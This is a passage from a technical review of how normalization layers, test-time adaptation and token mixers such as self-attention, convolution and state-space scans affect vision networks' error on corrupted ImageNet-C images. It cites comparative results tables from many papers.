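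*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) points out that re-estimating normalization statistics can exactly undo a corruption only if the corruption turns every value $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ at all positions and in all images. Burns and Steinhardt broke this condition by covering all but the central quarter of each image with a black border, which changed only the outer positions. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, new statistics lowered accuracy on the bordered images from 22.6% to 11.8%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell below 50% in the worst case when all the test images belonged to one class, because normalizing with the new statistics removed features of that class as if they were a distortion.

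Re-estimating the statistics can also lower accuracy on uncorrupted images. Nado and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. Pretraining on very large collections seems to remove the problem that re-estimation solves. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from 66.6 to 56.7 when the model was trained on ImageNet alone. When the same design was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE was 51.7 before re-estimation and 51.6 after.

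These experiments measure adaptation at test time, not how well batch normalization works in an unchanged network. In the standard ImageNet-C test, a network processes each image independently, while an adapted network also uses other images with the same corruption. Re-estimation lowers ResNet-50's mean corrupted error to 49.3%, close to the 48.0% that Bai and colleagues measured for DeiT-S after 100 epochs, but DeiT-S did not use other test images. Judging the design requires training the same network with different kinds of normalization and testing each version without adaptation.

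### The same network with other normalization

Few published experiments do this on ImageNet-C. In the most useful one, Schneider and colleagues trained three ResNets for 100 epochs with group normalization and again without normalization. The unnormalized networks used Fixup, a weight initialization that lets deep networks train without normalization. The table gives mCE. The last column is for the adapted networks and isn't part of the like-for-like comparison.

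| Network | Batch | Group | None (Fixup) | Batch, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

Replacing batch normalization with group normalization lowers mCE by 3.2 on average, and removing normalization lowers it by 2.4. The networks aren't perfectly matched, because the ResNet-50 with batch normalization was a ready-made network from the PyTorch library. Clean accuracy can't explain the Fixup result for ResNet-50, though, because the Fixup network had a slightly higher clean error (24.2% against 23.9%).

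*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* also reports that mean corrupted error fell from 59.8% with batch normalization to 56.4% with group normalization in ResNet-50, and from 66.3% to 64.9% in ResNet-18. Schneider and colleagues measured a similar drop for ResNet-50, from 61.1% to 57.3%, on a shuffled mixture of all the corruptions. The reduction of three or four points for ResNet-50 is therefore probably real, even though neither study reports repeated training runs for it.

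Group normalization usually lowers clean accuracy slightly compared with batch normalization. *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) reports 75.7% for ResNet-50 with group normalization and 76.3% with batch normalization, both trained with the same 100-epoch recipe. If clean accuracy fell by a similar amount in the corruption experiments, better classification in general can't explain group normalization's lower corruption error.

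The same paper offers an explanation for part of the gain. A batch normalization layer with the wrong statistics passes wrongly scaled features to the next one, so errors can build up across layers. A group normalization layer in between rescales the features using the current image, which interrupts the build-up. In one test, random errors in the stored statistics of ResNet-50's first six blocks did less harm when group normalization replaced one of the three batch normalizations in each block. That arrangement also had the best clean accuracy, at 77.4%. Wang and colleagues gained little by removing two of the three batch normalizations in each block, perhaps because the remaining one still used clean statistics.

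Mixed groups like the one in the worked example are a likely reason that group normalization recovers so much less than re-estimation. Re-estimated batch normalization corrects each channel separately, and because it averages over many images, it removes the corruption's shared effect and keeps the differences between images. Instance normalization also corrects each channel separately, but it removes each image's own contrast along with the corruption's effect. ResNet-50's mean corrupted error was 65.6% with instance normalization, about six points higher than with batch normalization.

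Results on individual corruptions fit this account. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) compares versions of VGG16, an older convolutional network. The version without normalization did better on noise and worse on fog and contrast, and the version with instance normalization did especially well on contrast. Small differences are weak evidence, however. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10-C, and many of the differences outside the noise category were no larger than the random error.

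None of these experiments covers layer normalization in a convolutional network. The obvious test would be to train ConvNeXt with batch normalization instead. For transformers, *Dynamic Token Normalization Improves Vision Transformers* (2021) replaces layer normalization with a layer that can also compute statistics across patches. Mean error on corrupted images fell from 42.8% to 40.6% in a small transformer and from 41.9% to 38.0% in a variant of it. (The paper calls this score mCE, but the values are plain error rates.) The small transformer improved most on fog (39% to 34%) and contrast (36% to 32%), where statistics from the whole image should help most. However, the ResNet line would predict its overall fall of 2.2 points from a rise of 0.9 points in clean accuracy.

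### Adapting with small or mixed batches

The type of normalization matters more when a network keeps learning during use. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied Tent, a method that adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalization layers to make the network's predictions more confident. With batch normalization, Tent also recomputes the statistics from each test batch. They identify three situations in which those statistics go wrong. If a batch mixes several corruptions, one mean and variance can't fit them all. If it contains only a few images, the estimates are noisy. If most of the images belong to a few classes, the statistics reflect those classes. Group and layer normalization avoid all three problems because they compute statistics separately for each image.

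The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5. SAR is the method that Niu and colleagues developed for group and layer normalization.

| Network | Unadapted | Tent, mixed corruptions | Tent, one image at a time | SAR, mixed corruptions | SAR, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 13.4 | 21.5 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
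| ViT-B, layer | 29.9 | 16.5 | 47.7 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

With one image at a time, the ResNet-50 with batch normalization does no better than chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. The other two networks do better, but Tent still makes them worse in three of four cases. Niu and colleagues traced these failures to a few images that produce very large weight updates, after which the network assigns every image to the same class. SAR skips images with very uncertain predictions and moves the weights towards values where small changes do little harm. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) again finds group and layer normalization more stable. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) finds that recomputed batch statistics are sensitive to batch size and to the number of corruptions in the mixture, while stored statistics are stable.

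The unadapted column can't serve as a test of group normalization because the weights of its two ResNet-50s come from different libraries, and the network with group normalization was trained with a newer recipe. That network leads by 12.6 points, but it leads by about 10 points even on brightness, the easiest corruption, so much of the gap probably comes from the recipe. In the matched comparisons above, the effect of group normalization is only three or four points, averaged over all severities.

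### Designs that replace normalization

A network without normalization has no stored statistics that can become outdated, but it also has none to re-estimate at test time. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that existing test-time adaptation methods don't directly apply to such networks.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced the normalization layers of transformers with Dynamic Tanh, which computes

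$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\tanh(\alpha x)$$

for each value separately, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. Their transformers matched or exceeded normalized ones in tasks that ranged from image recognition to language modelling. Those results concern ordinary accuracy, so any effect on corruption error has to be worked out from the formula. Since $\alpha$ is fixed after training, the layer can't adjust to an image with low contrast. If $\alpha=0.05$, halving a feature from 10 to 5 lowers the output by 47%, almost as much as with no correction. If $\alpha=0.25$, the output falls by only 14%, because tanh is nearly flat for large values. Dynamic Tanh might therefore protect strong features against a loss of contrast and leave weak ones exposed.

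*ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, keeps normalization but replaces layer normalization with RMSNorm, which is now standard in language models. RMSNorm divides the features by the square root of their mean square and doesn't subtract a mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_c=\gamma_c\,\frac{x_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}x_j^2+\epsilon}} .$$

If a corruption halves all the features at a position, RMSNorm's output hardly changes, because the root mean square it divides by also halves. Layer normalization behaves the same way. If the corruption adds the same amount to every feature, only layer normalization removes the addition, because it subtracts the mean. Replacing layer normalization with RMSNorm raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Running both versions of ViT-B on ImageNet-C would show, without new training, whether subtracting the mean matters for corrupted images.

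## Is self-attention itself the cause?

DeiT-S also differs from a convolutional network in its token mixer, self-attention. Bai and colleagues credited self-attention with the transformer's lower corruption error, but Wang and colleagues matched DeiT-S's error without it. Self-attention therefore isn't necessary for that level of error, though it could still be one of several ways to reach it. The clearest test is to change the token mixer and keep the rest of the network fixed.

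### How token mixers combine positions

Write $z_i$ for a mixer's output at position $i$. In attention, it is a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The self-attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on the image. Average pooling gives each of $n$ neighbouring positions the same weight, $1/n$. A depthwise convolution gives each neighbour a learned weight, which can be negative, differs between channels and stays the same for every image. A token-mixing MLP passes one channel's values at all positions through a small network whose weights are also fixed after training. *Vision Transformer* (2022) describes MLP-Mixer as combining such a network with a second one that processes each patch separately.

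To see how these differences affect noise, suppose a channel has the value 10 at three positions on an object and 0 at two background positions, and each value receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. Pooling all five positions gives 6 on average, with a noise standard deviation of 3/√5 ≈ 1.3. If attention gives each object position a weight of 0.3 and each background position 0.05, the output is 9 on average, with a noise standard deviation of 1.6. Attention removes nearly as much noise as pooling and keeps much more of the object's signal. A convolution that subtracts one position from its neighbour raises the noise standard deviation to 4.2.

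But strong noise can weaken the averaging, because attention computes its weights from the noisy features. If noise multiplies one object position's weight by six relative to the others, the weights become 0.72, 0.12, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, and the noise level rises to 2.2.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes attention as a trainable form of smoothing. Park and Kim found that attention layers in a ViT almost always reduced the fine detail in the feature maps, though they increased it in the early layers. The small networks between the attention layers increased fine detail, as ResNet's convolutions generally did.

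They also added noise of one spatial frequency at a time to the images. Fine noise hurt ResNet most and coarse noise hurt ViT most. Chen and colleagues found the same in their study of large kernels. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed fine detail from the images and found that convolutional networks depend on it more than ViTs do.

A single attention head can't amplify independent noise in its values, because its weights are positive and sum to one. But a transformer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs with learned weights that can be negative. *Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2021) uses nine heads to imitate a 3×3 convolution, with each head looking at one position in the window. If the layer subtracts the output of one of these heads from that of another, it detects edges and amplifies fine detail. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision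 Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that a whole attention block can act only as a low-pass filter, and that its other parts merely slow the loss of fine detail. Trained attention layers tend to smooth, but the attention formula doesn't force them to.

The low-pass account also does not clearly separate the effect of attention from that of the stem. A ViT with 16×16 patches combines 256 pixels into each token before the first attention layer, so its resistance to fine noise may come from the patches. Measuring Swin, which uses attention with 4×4 patches, in the same way would help separate the two effects.

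Park and Kim doubt that attention's usefulness comes from its long reach. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images, they limited attention to 5×5 neighbourhoods on an 8×8 grid and got a lower test error than with attention over the whole grid. Limiting it to 3×3 gave a similar test error but clearly lower robustness on the corrupted version of the dataset. They conclude that weights adapted to each image matter more than reach. However, a 5×5 neighbourhood covers 39% of such a small grid, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

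### Adding attention to ResNets

Bai and colleagues supported their claim about self-attention with a hybrid network. They fed the output of ResNet-18's fourth block group into DeiT-Mini, a transformer with about 10 million weights. The hybrid has about 21 million weights, similar to ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and they trained all three with the DeiT recipe for this comparison.

The hybrid's accuracy was 1.1 points higher than ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 7.7 and 4.8 points under this recipe, so the hybrid closed about a seventh of the gap on ImageNet-A and half of it on Stylized-ImageNet. The paper shows the ImageNet-C result only in a bar chart.

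Even a clear gain on ImageNet-C would not show that attention is the cause, because the added transformer blocks also bring layer normalization, GELU and a wide two-layer network. The hybrid kept ResNet's stem and remained less robust than DeiT-S, as one would expect if splitting the image into patches improves robustness.

Park and Kim replaced some of ResNet-50's convolution blocks with local-attention blocks. On both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, their network was more accurate than the convolutional networks they tested. This experiment again changed whole blocks rather than attention alone, and it used small images.

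d'Ascoli and colleagues made a narrower change. They took trained ResNets with an updated design, called ResNet-RS, and replaced the 3×3 convolutions in the last stage with attention layers that initially imitated those convolutions. They then trained the networks for another 50 epochs with DeiT's augmentation. The smallest network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 36.8% to 48.0%, and its clean accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.0%.

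Most of that gain may not come from attention. The extra training used larger images (224 pixels instead of 160), and the new network needs almost four times as much computation. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave the original network the same extra training without attention, its clean accuracy reached 80.4%, so attention accounted for only 0.6 of the 2.2 points. They did not report an ImageNet-C score for that control. The original network was also unusually weak on corrupted images, scoring 36.8%, compared with the 39.2% that Rusak and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50.

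The new network improved on all corruption categories, but the largest gains were on images with low contrast, bad weather or blur. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that attention helps to separate objects from the background. These results are evidence against the idea that attention mainly averages out noise, but only weak evidence, because the noise has already passed through most of the network before it reaches the last stage.

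### ViT against BiT

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared ViT with BiT, a scaled-up ResNet, using versions of both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ViT-L has an mCE of 45.45 at 85.2% clean accuracy, and a BiT network with similar computation has an mCE of 58.27 at 84.7%. The half-point difference in clean accuracy is far too small to explain a gap of almost 13 in mCE. But the networks also differ in their stems, optimizers and regularization, so the comparison is evidence that transformers as a whole are more robust, rather than that attention is the cause. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) finds ViT-S more robust than ResNet-50 under a shared training recipe and credits attention, but this comparison also only supports transformers as a whole.

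At severity 5, ViT generally did better than BiT on corruptions, but not on contrast. BiT's group normalization, which uses statistics from the whole image, may explain this exception. In d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment, where the rest of the ResNet stayed in place, contrast was among the corruptions on which performance improved most.

Paul and Chen also added wave patterns of many frequencies to the images. The median error over all frequencies was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L. BiT has no self-attention, so most of this improvement can come from a larger network and more training data.

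Another argument for attention is that transformers cope well with occlusion, for which Park and Kim cite Naseer and colleagues (2021). When Paul and Chen masked half of each image, ViT-L lost 22.6 points of accuracy and BiT lost 27. As with large kernels, this is only indirect evidence about corruption error.

Paul and Chen tested attention directly by comparing ResNet-50 with convolutional networks that include various attention modules. Most of these modules improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The comparison did not include ImageNet-C, and they acknowledge that the training set-ups differ from ViT's.

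### Swin against ConvNeXt

Self-attention does not appear to be enough to lower corruption error. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, Swin-T uses self-attention but has a mean corrupted error of 48.4%, which is 5.8 points higher than the ResNet line predicts from its clean accuracy. DeiT-S, which also uses self-attention, is well below the line, and ConvNeXt-T, which doesn't, is close to it. The three networks had different training recipes, so these distances don't measure the effect of design alone.

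The gap between Swin and ConvNeXt changes at larger model sizes. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) lists true mCE for both families. The table gives these values for 224×224 images, with clean accuracy in per cent in brackets.

| Size and training data | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, ImageNet | 62.0 (81.3) | 53.2 (82.1) |
| Small, ImageNet | 52.7 (83.0) | 51.2 (83.1) |
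| Base, ImageNet | 54.4 (83.5) | 46.8 (83.8) |
| Base, ImageNet-21K first | 42.0 (85.2) | 41.9 (85.8) |
| Large, ImageNet-21K first | 38.0 (86.3) | 38.3 (86.8) |

ConvNeXt's corruption error is lower than Swin's by 8.8 points at the smallest size, 1.5 at the next and 7.6 at the third. With pretraining, the two families are equal. Swin-T's poor result therefore shows that attention doesn't guarantee low corruption error, but it doesn't show that windowed attention is worse than convolution.

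Much of Swin's corruption error seems to come from parts other than attention. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) made the patches overlap and added convolutions to the feed-forward blocks. The reported corruption error score fell by 7.86 for Swin-T and by 2.41 for DeiT-S.

### MLP-Mixer and VMamba

MLP-Mixer uses patches like ViT's but no attention. According to *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), the base version with 16×16 patches has an accuracy of 76.5% on clean images and 47.0% on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 67.35. A standard ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy has an mCE of 76.7. The large Mixer has an mCE of 75.84, although its clean accuracy is only 71.8%.

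Mixer-B's advantage could come from training. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with RandAug and Mixup has a mean corruption error of 52.3% at 75.7% clean accuracy, slightly better than Mixer-B's 53.0%. ViT-B is a more useful comparison because it uses 16×16 patches, as Mixer-B does. It has 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C at 81.4% clean accuracy. Mixer-B and ViT-B both have about 1.3 points less corruption error than the ResNet line predicts, if the line still holds slightly below the range used to fit it. Attention makes the network much more accurate, but on these figures it doesn't add effective robustness. This is only suggestive, because differences in training could hide an effect.

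State-space mixers are a newer alternative. They scan the positions in order and update a hidden state $h_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t .$$

Each output is thus a weighted sum of the current input and the inputs before it on the path. VMamba scans the image horizontally and vertically. It computes $B$, $C$ and the step size from the image, so its weights adapt to the content, as attention weights do.

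*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) compared VMamba with transformers on 19 corruption types. It labels the scores mCE, but they look like plain averages, because DeiT-S scores 41.2, close to its mean corrupted error of 42.8% on the usual 15 types. The table gives these scores, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Size | VMamba | Swin | DeiT |
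|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 40.0 (82.2) | 45.9 (81.2) | – |
| Small | 35.5 (83.5) | 41.0 (83.2) | 41.2 (79.8) |
| Base | 35.7 (83.2) | 40.2 (83.5) | 36.7 (81.8) |

VMamba has a pyramid of shrinking grids much like Swin's, and its corruption error is 4.5 to 5.9 points lower than Swin's at similar clean accuracy. A mixer without attention can therefore do better than one with it. But VMamba-B's error is only one point lower than DeiT-B's, although its clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher. On the ResNet line, that accuracy gap would predict an error about three points lower.

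Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba's robustness scales poorly, since the base model is no more robust than the small one. Clean accuracy doesn't improve between the two either, so the problem isn't specific to corruption. Scores for VMamba can also refer to different designs, because *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tests two versions.

### Changing only the mixer

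Yu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They built networks from a common block, in which a token mixer and a small two-layer network each have their own normalization and skip connection, and varied the mixer.

Clean accuracy depends little on the mixer. With about 5 billion operations per image, the network reached 79.3% with no mixing in its blocks, 79.5% with fixed random mixing in the last two stages and 81.6% with average pooling. The network without mixers still combines positions through the convolutions that shrink the grid between stages. A version without mixers or these convolutions, using DeiT-S's constant grid, reached 68.2%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S.

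Comparing ConvFormer and CAFormer helps test whether self-attention itself lowers corruption error. ConvFormer uses 7×7 depthwise convolutions in all four stages. CAFormer replaces them with self-attention in the last two stages, but has the same number of blocks and channels and needs nearly the same computation. The table gives mCE after training on ImageNet alone, with clean accuracy (%) in brackets. For the larger images, Yu and colleagues trained the networks for 30 more epochs at that size.

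| Size | ConvFormer, 224 pixels | CAFormer, 224 pixels | ConvFormer, 384 pixels | CAFormer, 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 51.7 (83.0) | 47.4 (83.6) | 51.0 (84.4) | 46.1 (85.0) |
| S36 | 47.1 (84.1) | 44.7 (84.5) | 47.7 (85.4) | 42.7 (85.7) |
| M36 | 46.5 (84.5) | 42.6 (85.2) | 48.4 (85.6) | 41.7 (86.2) |
| B36 | 46.3 (84.8) | 42.6 (85.5) | 48.1 (85.7) | 42.8 (86.4) |

At 224 pixels, attention lowers mCE at every model size, by 3.6 on average, or about 2.8 points of mean corrupted error. It also raises clean accuracy by 0.6 points, which explains roughly half of the improvement, judging by the ResNet line. Consistent with this, CAFormer-S36 has an mCE 1.8 lower than ConvFormer-M36 at the same clean accuracy of 84.5%, or about 1.4 points less mean corrupted error. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, attention lowers mCE by 2.9 on average, and by a little over 1 after accounting for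 clean accuracy.

This is the best available estimate of attention's own effect at the usual image size, and it is much smaller than the 5 points that Wang and colleagues gained from 16×16 patches. Its error could be as large as the estimate itself. Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer with AdamW and CAFormer with LAMB, an optimizer suited to large batches, and report only one score per network. ConvFormer's mixer also has an extra activation, and its kernels cover only part of the grid, so swapping it for attention changes more than whether the weights adapt to the image.

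Yu and colleagues' table also includes a Robust-ResNet, but its score of 34.9 is Wang and colleagues' plain average, not an mCE, so its apparent large lead over CAFormer is misleading. The equivalent mCE would be about 44 or 45, between those of ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-M36, even though the Robust-ResNet's clean accuracy is only 81.6%.

Attention has a larger advantage at 384 pixels, where it lowers mCE by 5.5 on average. Moving to 384 pixels raised clean accuracy in all 25 networks that Yu and colleagues list at both sizes. It lowered mCE in 10 of the 11 Swin and CAFormer networks but raised it in 10 of the 14 purely convolutional ones. One possible reason is that a 7×7 kernel covers a smaller share of the larger grid, while CAFormer's attention still covers all of it. Training ConvFormer with kernels that grow with the image would test this.

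The swap makes a bigger difference on ImageNet-A. CAFormer's accuracy there is 8.1 points higher than ConvFormer's on average at 224 pixels, and 3.3 points higher in the pair with equal clean accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the average difference is only 1.1 points. The lack of attention may therefore partly explain why the Robust-ResNets do worse on ImageNet-A.

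## Which changes to transformers lower corruption error?

Several groups have redesigned vision transformers for robustness, usually keeping self-attention and changing either how it assigns weights or the parts around it. Most of the redesigned networks also classify clean images better, which would lower corruption error by itself. The three sizes of DeiT show roughly how much. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 71.1 at 72.2% clean accuracy for DeiT-Ti, the smallest, 54.6 at 79.9% for DeiT-S, and 48.5 at 82.0% for DeiT-B. So mCE falls by 2.1 per point of clean accuracy between the first two sizes and by 2.9 between the last two, compared with about 3 for the ResNet line when converted to mCE.

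### One change at a time in DeiT-Ti

Mao and colleagues changed one part of DeiT-Ti at a time. The last column of the table shows how much mCE would change if it depended only on clean accuracy, at 2.1 points of mCE per point of accuracy.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Change in mCE | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Convolutional stem | 73.6 | 69.2 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
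| Stem with attention between neighbouring patches | 74.9 | 69.6 | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| No position codes | 68.3 | 82.4 | +11.3 | +8.4 |
| No class token | 72.4 | 70.0 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9 | 67.7 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 76.9 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| Convolution in the feed-forward network | 73.9 | 65.0 | −6.1 | −3.6 |
| Last two blocks on a coarser grid | 74.8 | 66.9 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
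| First two blocks on a finer grid | 73.8 | 76.4 | +5.3 | −3.4 |

Adding a depthwise convolution to the feed-forward network, the two-layer half of each block, lets neighbouring patches exchange information there. This is the only change that clearly lowers mCE by more than clean accuracy predicts. It was also one of the two changes that lowered the errors of Swin-T and DeiT-S in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*.

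The most surprising result is that a finer grid raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points but worsens mCE by 5.3. These networks presumably start from 8×8 patches instead of 16×16, so the result agrees with the patch-size experiments on convolutional networks. With both a finer grid at the start and a coarser one at the end, clean accuracy reaches 76.4%, but mCE is 71.5, no better than in the original. The same pattern appears in PVT-Small, a transformer whose grid starts fine and shrinks in stages. Its clean accuracy is the same as DeiT-S's, but its mCE is 66.9, more than 12 points worse.

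A transformer needs some kind of position encoding, but the kind hardly affects corruption error. The four kinds that Mao and colleagues tried gave mCEs between 71.1 and 72.5. The number of attention heads matters more, but adding heads doesn't always help. A single head gave an mCE of 79.5, and 12 heads did slightly worse than eight.

The class token is an extra token that gathers information from the patches for the final classification. Without it, the network averages the patches. In their main text, Mao and colleagues judge each change by accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack, which rises from 22.3% to 28.4% when they drop the class token. The effect on corruption error is much smaller, and a difference of 1.1 in mCE between single runs could be due to chance.

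### Robust Vision Transformer

Mao and colleagues' Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) combines the convolutional stem, the coarser final grid, more heads, the convolution in the feed-forward network and average pooling in place of the class token. The reductions in DeiT-Ti's mCE from making each change separately add up to 16.7, but making them all together lowers it by 12.9, so the benefits overlap somewhat. RVT\* adds two more techniques. The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in per cent in brackets.

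| Size | DeiT | RVT | RVT\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 71.1 (72.2) | 58.2 (78.4) | 57.0 (79.2) |
| Small | 54.6 (79.9) | 50.1 (81.7) | 49.4 (81.9) |
| Base | 48.5 (82.0) | 47.3 (82.5) | 46.8 (82.7) |

RVT's mCE advantage over DeiT shrinks from 12.9 in the smallest network to 1.2 in the largest. At every size, the advantage is slightly smaller than the rise in clean accuracy predicts. RVT classifies images more accurately than DeiT for about the same computation and keeps DeiT's resistance to corruption, but doesn't seem to improve that resistance. ConViT-S, a transformer whose attention has a built-in bias towards convolution, has an mCE of 49.8 at 81.5% clean accuracy, about the same as RVT-S, but needs somewhat more computation.

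One of the two techniques in RVT\* changes the attention formula. Position-aware attention scaling multiplies each attention score by a learned factor for that pair of positions:

$$\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}\odot\frac{W_p}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

The matrix $W_p$ is the same for every image and replaces the usual position encoding. If noise gives two unrelated positions a score of 4, a learned factor of 0.1 lowers it to 0.4. This reduces the pair's weight from about 55 to 1.5, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

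The other technique, patch-wise augmentation, belongs to the training recipe. It randomly crops or flips individual patches of the training images, or adds weak Gaussian noise to them. Mao and colleagues test the two techniques separately only under adversarial attack, where the new scaling raised RVT-Ti's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points over ordinary position codes and patch-wise augmentation raised it by about 7. On ImageNet-C they report only the combined effect, which lowers mCE by 0.5 to 1.2 for RVT. The reduction is larger in some other transformers, up to 3.2 in DeiT-Ti (from 71.1 to 67.9). If the two techniques contribute in similar proportions here, the new scaling accounts for little of the improvement. The added noise also makes the training images a little more like the test images.

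### Attention over channels

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* proposes Fully Attentional Networks (FAN), which extend attention from positions to channels. The motivation is that a transformer's patches form groups, such as object and background. In a ViT-S fed with noise, the disturbance and the number of distinct groups decreased together from block to block.

They explain the grouping with the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what matters. If $X$ is a noisy observation of a clean signal $X'$, the best code $Z$ minimizes

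$$I(X,Z)-I(Z,X'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The code should carry little of the noisy input but as much as possible of the clean signal. To link this to attention, they treat each group as a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu_c$ and assume that all the clouds have the same shape $\Sigma$. One step towards the best code then assigns patch $x_i$ to group $c$ with weight

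$$p_{ic}=\frac{\exp(2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(2\mu_{c'}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}$$

and moves each centre to a weighted sum of the patches, up to a scaling factor. This closely resembles self-attention, with the centres as keys and the patches as queries.

Attention differs slightly from the clustering step, however. The weights for each patch sum to one across the groups in clustering, while the weights for each output sum to one across the patches in attention. Every attention output can therefore put most of its weight on the same patch. The derivation makes it plausible that attention groups similar patches, but it doesn't show that grouping lowers corruption error.

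The channel module is easier to test. FAN's designers compared three versions. The first applies ordinary self-attention to channels, so each channel becomes a weighted average of all the others. The second, squeeze-and-excitation, multiplies each channel by a factor based on its average value. The third, their own efficient channel attention, also uses one factor per channel, but takes account of where in the image the channel is active:

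$$\mathrm{ECA}(Z)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W\sigma(Z))\,\sigma(\bar Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt n}\right)\odot \mathrm{MLP}(Z).$$

Here $Z$ has one row per channel and one column for each of $n$ positions, and $\bar Z$ is the average over channels. The softmax $\sigma$ turns each row into a map of where that channel is strongest. The product compares this map with the average map, and the sigmoid turns the result into a factor between 0 and 1.

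| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, no channel attention | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| FAN, channel self-attention | 81.3 | 51.4 |
| FAN, squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| FAN, efficient channel attention | 82.5 | 47.7 |

From the first row to the last, mCE falls by 8.5. The gain in clean accuracy alone would predict a fall of 7.8, at 3 points of mCE per point of accuracy. The lead over this ViT-S may also be smaller than it looks, because Mao and colleagues list DeiT-S, which has almost the same design and recipe, at 54.6, compared with 56.2 for this ViT-S.

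Some of the gain probably comes from other parts. The FAN networks that were compared with other designs also have a depthwise convolution in the feed-forward network, the change that helped DeiT-Ti most. They also have two added blocks that update only the class token, and a learned scale on the branch that each skip connection bypasses. The best network in the ablation has the same scores as the FAN network in those comparisons, so it probably includes the convolution. If the other two FAN networks in the ablation don't, their channel modules can do better than their results show.

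Channel attention also appears to help convolutional networks. Squeeze-and-excitation lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 69.7 to 63.1 and raised clean accuracy from 79.0% to 79.8%. But the baseline looks unusually weak, since Mao and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy at 65.5. From that baseline, the drop would be 2.4, exactly the amount expected from the rise in clean accuracy. Adding the FAN block to ConvNeXt-T lowered its mCE by only 1.7.

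### When every patch attends to the same few

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* that nearly all outputs in FAN and other transformers attend to the same very few patches. They call this token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise to an image, attention moved to completely different patches. A network that relies on a handful of patches can lose much of its information at once if it attends to the wrong ones.

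One possible cause is that transformers reuse some patch tokens to store information about the whole image and discard the local detail. *Thicker and Quicker* (Fuller, Yassin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this finding to Darcet and colleagues. Other tokens could then get information about the whole image by attending to the reused ones.

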